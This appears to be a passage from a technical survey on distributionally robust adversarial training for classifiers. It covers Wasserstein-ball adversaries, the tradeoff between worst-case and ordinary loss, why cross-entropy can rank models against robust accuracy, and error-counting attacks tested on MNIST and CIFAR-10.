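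Their remedy uses a separate adversary for each problem. The first allows for sampling error by choosing a distribution within a W₁ distance ε₁ of the training data. It may also flip labels, with each flip counting toward that distance. The second then moves every input by up to ε₂. For logistic regression, the loss under the second adversary is again log(1 + exp(ε₂‖w‖* − margin)). Like the ordinary logistic loss, this is convex and has a slope of at most 1 in the margin. The convex program that Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues derived for uncertain labels therefore still works when this loss replaces the ordinary one.

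A ball large enough to contain the population also contains many distributions that are very different from it. Selvi and colleagues shrink this set of distributions with an auxiliary data set, such as synthetic data or data from a related source. If the population is within ε₁ of the training data and within some other distance of the auxiliary data, the learner needs protection only against distributions in the intersection of the two balls. The exact problem is NP-hard even with one point in each data set, so they solve a convex approximation that gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

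They tested the methods on distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, with 1,000 training images from MNIST and 1,000 auxiliary images of digits written by other people. The table gives the percentage of errors on test images, averaged over 25 runs.

| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, both data sets | Adversarial with one ball | Adversarial with intersecting balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
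| None | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.19 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| ℓ1, 68/255 | 2.17 | 1.84 | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| ℓ2, 128/255 | 99.93 | 3.36 | 2.54 | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 100.00 | 2.60 | 2.38 | 2.20 | 1.95 |

On ten small data sets from a public repository, with synthetic auxiliary data and an ℓ2 attack of 0.05, the five methods, in the same order, had average errors of 23.2%, 21.7%, 19.3%, 17.8% and 16.3%. The method of intersecting balls had the lowest error on every data set.

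Most of the improvement on the digits comes from the first ball. Part of it may be ordinary regularization, since the W₁ ball penalizes the norm of w while the first three methods have no penalty. A logistic regression with 784 weights and 1,000 images can easily overfit without one. A comparison with an adversarial method that uses a plain norm penalty would have shown how much the ball itself adds. Selvi and colleagues chose the radii by cross-validation, so the good results do not depend on the balls containing the population distribution. They note that the second ball stops helping when training data are plentiful, because its radius cannot fall below the distance between the two sources.

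Unlimited data would remove overfitting but not every conflict between ordinary and worst-case loss. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, studied these conflicts with the population distribution known exactly. Suppose that y = 2x + noise, where the input and the noise both have mean zero and variance 1, and that we predict y with wx. With w = 2, the mean squared error is 1, and a W₂ adversary with ε = 0.5 can raise it to 4. Choosing w ≈ 1.42 minimizes the worst-case error, at 3.48, but raises the ordinary error to 1.33. Not every problem has this conflict. For two Gaussian classes and Euclidean perturbations, Mehrabi and colleagues found a linear classifier that is the best by both measures.

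### Which losses rank models by their errors

All of these bounds concern a loss, but users usually care about errors. By the theorem of Le and colleagues mentioned earlier, if worst-case loss and robust accuracy (the share of correct predictions under the worst distribution in the ball) must rank every pair of models the same way for every data set and radius, then the loss must essentially count errors. The proof starts with data without an adversary.

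1. Suppose that two correct predictions for the same label have different losses, say 0.1 and 0.5, and that some error has a loss of 3. A model with a loss of 0.1 on 95% of the points and 3 on the rest averages 0.245. A model that is always correct with a loss of 0.5 ranks below it. So all correct predictions for a label must have the same loss.
2. Suppose that correct predictions have a loss of 0 and two errors have losses of 1 and 3. A model that makes the cheaper error on 60% of the points averages 0.6, and one that makes the dearer error on 40% averages 1.2. The model with more errors ranks higher, so all errors for a label must have the same loss.
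3. Comparing errors on two different labels in this way shows that an error must add the same amount for every label.
4. For a positive radius, spread the points so far apart that the adversary can carry almost no mass from one to another, and keep each model's predictions constant around each point. The adversary then has almost no effect, and the same examples work.

Cross-entropy, the hinge loss and the logistic loss all fail in step 1, because they reward confidence in a prediction that is already correct.

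A second theorem shows that, for every positive radius and every p, there are data and two models for which the model with almost no robust accuracy has a lower worst-case cross-entropy than the one with perfect robust accuracy. Suppose, for example, that the adversary is pointwise and that there are ten classes, so far apart that no attack brings an image near another class.

| | Model A | Model B |
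|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label, clean image | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Probability of the correct label, attacked image | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Highest probability of a wrong label, attacked image | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Worst-case cross-entropy | 0.71 | 1.66 |
| Robust accuracy | 0% | 100% |

Model B divides the remaining 0.81 equally among nine wrong labels, so the correct label always has the highest probability. Minimizing worst-case cross-entropy would still select Model A.

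With two classes, the reversal requires more carefully chosen probabilities, because every error has a higher loss than every correct prediction. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.499 on 99 of 100 attacked points and 0.99 on the last makes 99 errors, with an average loss of 0.688. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.5001 on every point makes no errors but has a higher average loss of 0.693.

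Such reversals are limited, because a worst-case cross-entropy of 0.1, for example, allows an error rate of at most about 14%. If the loss bound holds for the population, as with the certificates of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, so does this bound on errors. A very low worst-case loss is therefore informative about errors by itself, but a small difference between two higher losses may not be.

### Attacks that count errors

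To measure robust accuracy directly, we should have the adversary use its budget to cause errors rather than raise the loss. If we know how far each input is from the nearest misclassified one, the best strategy is to start with the inputs that have the shortest distances. Suppose that four inputs are at distances of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 from an error, with p = 2 and ε = 1. The squared distances are 0.25, 1, 2.25 and 9, and the total budget is 4. Moving the first three inputs uses 3.5, and the remaining 0.5 is enough to move 1/18 of the last input's probability mass. Accuracy falls to about 24%, while a pointwise adversary with the same radius can reduce it only to 50%.

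These distances are hard to compute for a neural network. Le and colleagues estimate them by moving each image towards a few of the most likely wrong labels until the prediction changes, then repeatedly halving the last step to find a point close to the boundary. A linear program then divides the budget among the images. Because the search may miss closer errors, the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

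Le and colleagues tested 18 networks on three image collections, and at p = 2 their new attack gave the lowest accuracy on all of them. For ten CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, average accuracy was 45.6% under the distributional attack of Bai and colleagues. It fell to 33.6% when Le and colleagues added more candidate points to that attack and optimized how the budget was divided, and to 29.5% under their new attack. The older attack had therefore missed many errors. The fine-tuning experiments on WideResNets used an attack of that older kind, so their reported distributional accuracies of 50% to 58% may also be too high.

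The largest CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack depended heavily on the adversary. It classified 93.7% of clean images correctly, but under the strongest attacks tried, its accuracy fell to 73.8% at p = ∞, 42.6% at p = 2 and 28.5% at p = 1. At p = ∞, existing attacks usually found more errors than the new search.

### Reversals among trained networks

The theorems allow any scoring function, including one that is confident and correct everywhere except at a single input. Trained networks are much more regular, so the theorems do not show how often cross-entropy ranks them wrongly. Le and colleagues compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others on the full test set. One of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the first network, at p = 1, 2 and ∞.

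For each of the eight pairs, Le and colleagues also selected a single test image on which the network with the lower loss had 0% accuracy and the other had 100%. These images show that trained networks can behave like the models in the theorem, but they are not evidence about whole data sets. All the comparisons also use the candidate points that the attack found rather than exact worst cases.

The mismatch also occurs in ordinary training. The first theorem holds without an adversary, yet people have long trained accurate classifiers with cross-entropy. In practice, the model that minimizes the loss needs to be accurate, which is a weaker requirement than ranking every pair of models correctly. Even this weaker requirement can fail when the class of models is limited. Le and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Ben-David and others in which the linear classifier that minimizes a convex loss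 is wrong almost everywhere, although another linear classifier is almost always right.

Robey and others, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero-sum game* (2024), pointed out a related fault, that an attacker who maximizes cross-entropy may miss an allowed perturbation that causes an error. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and two wrong labels 0.30 each, while another gives the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.50. The first has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second causes an error. In a non-zero-sum game, the attacker and the learner have different objectives, so the attacker can look for errors while the learner still minimizes a smooth loss.

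This fixes the attack but not how the learner ranks the models. In the ten-class example, an attacker who looks for errors finds one on every image for Model A and on none for Model B. But the cross-entropy on the attacked images is 0.71 for A and 1.66 for B, so minimizing it still selects A.
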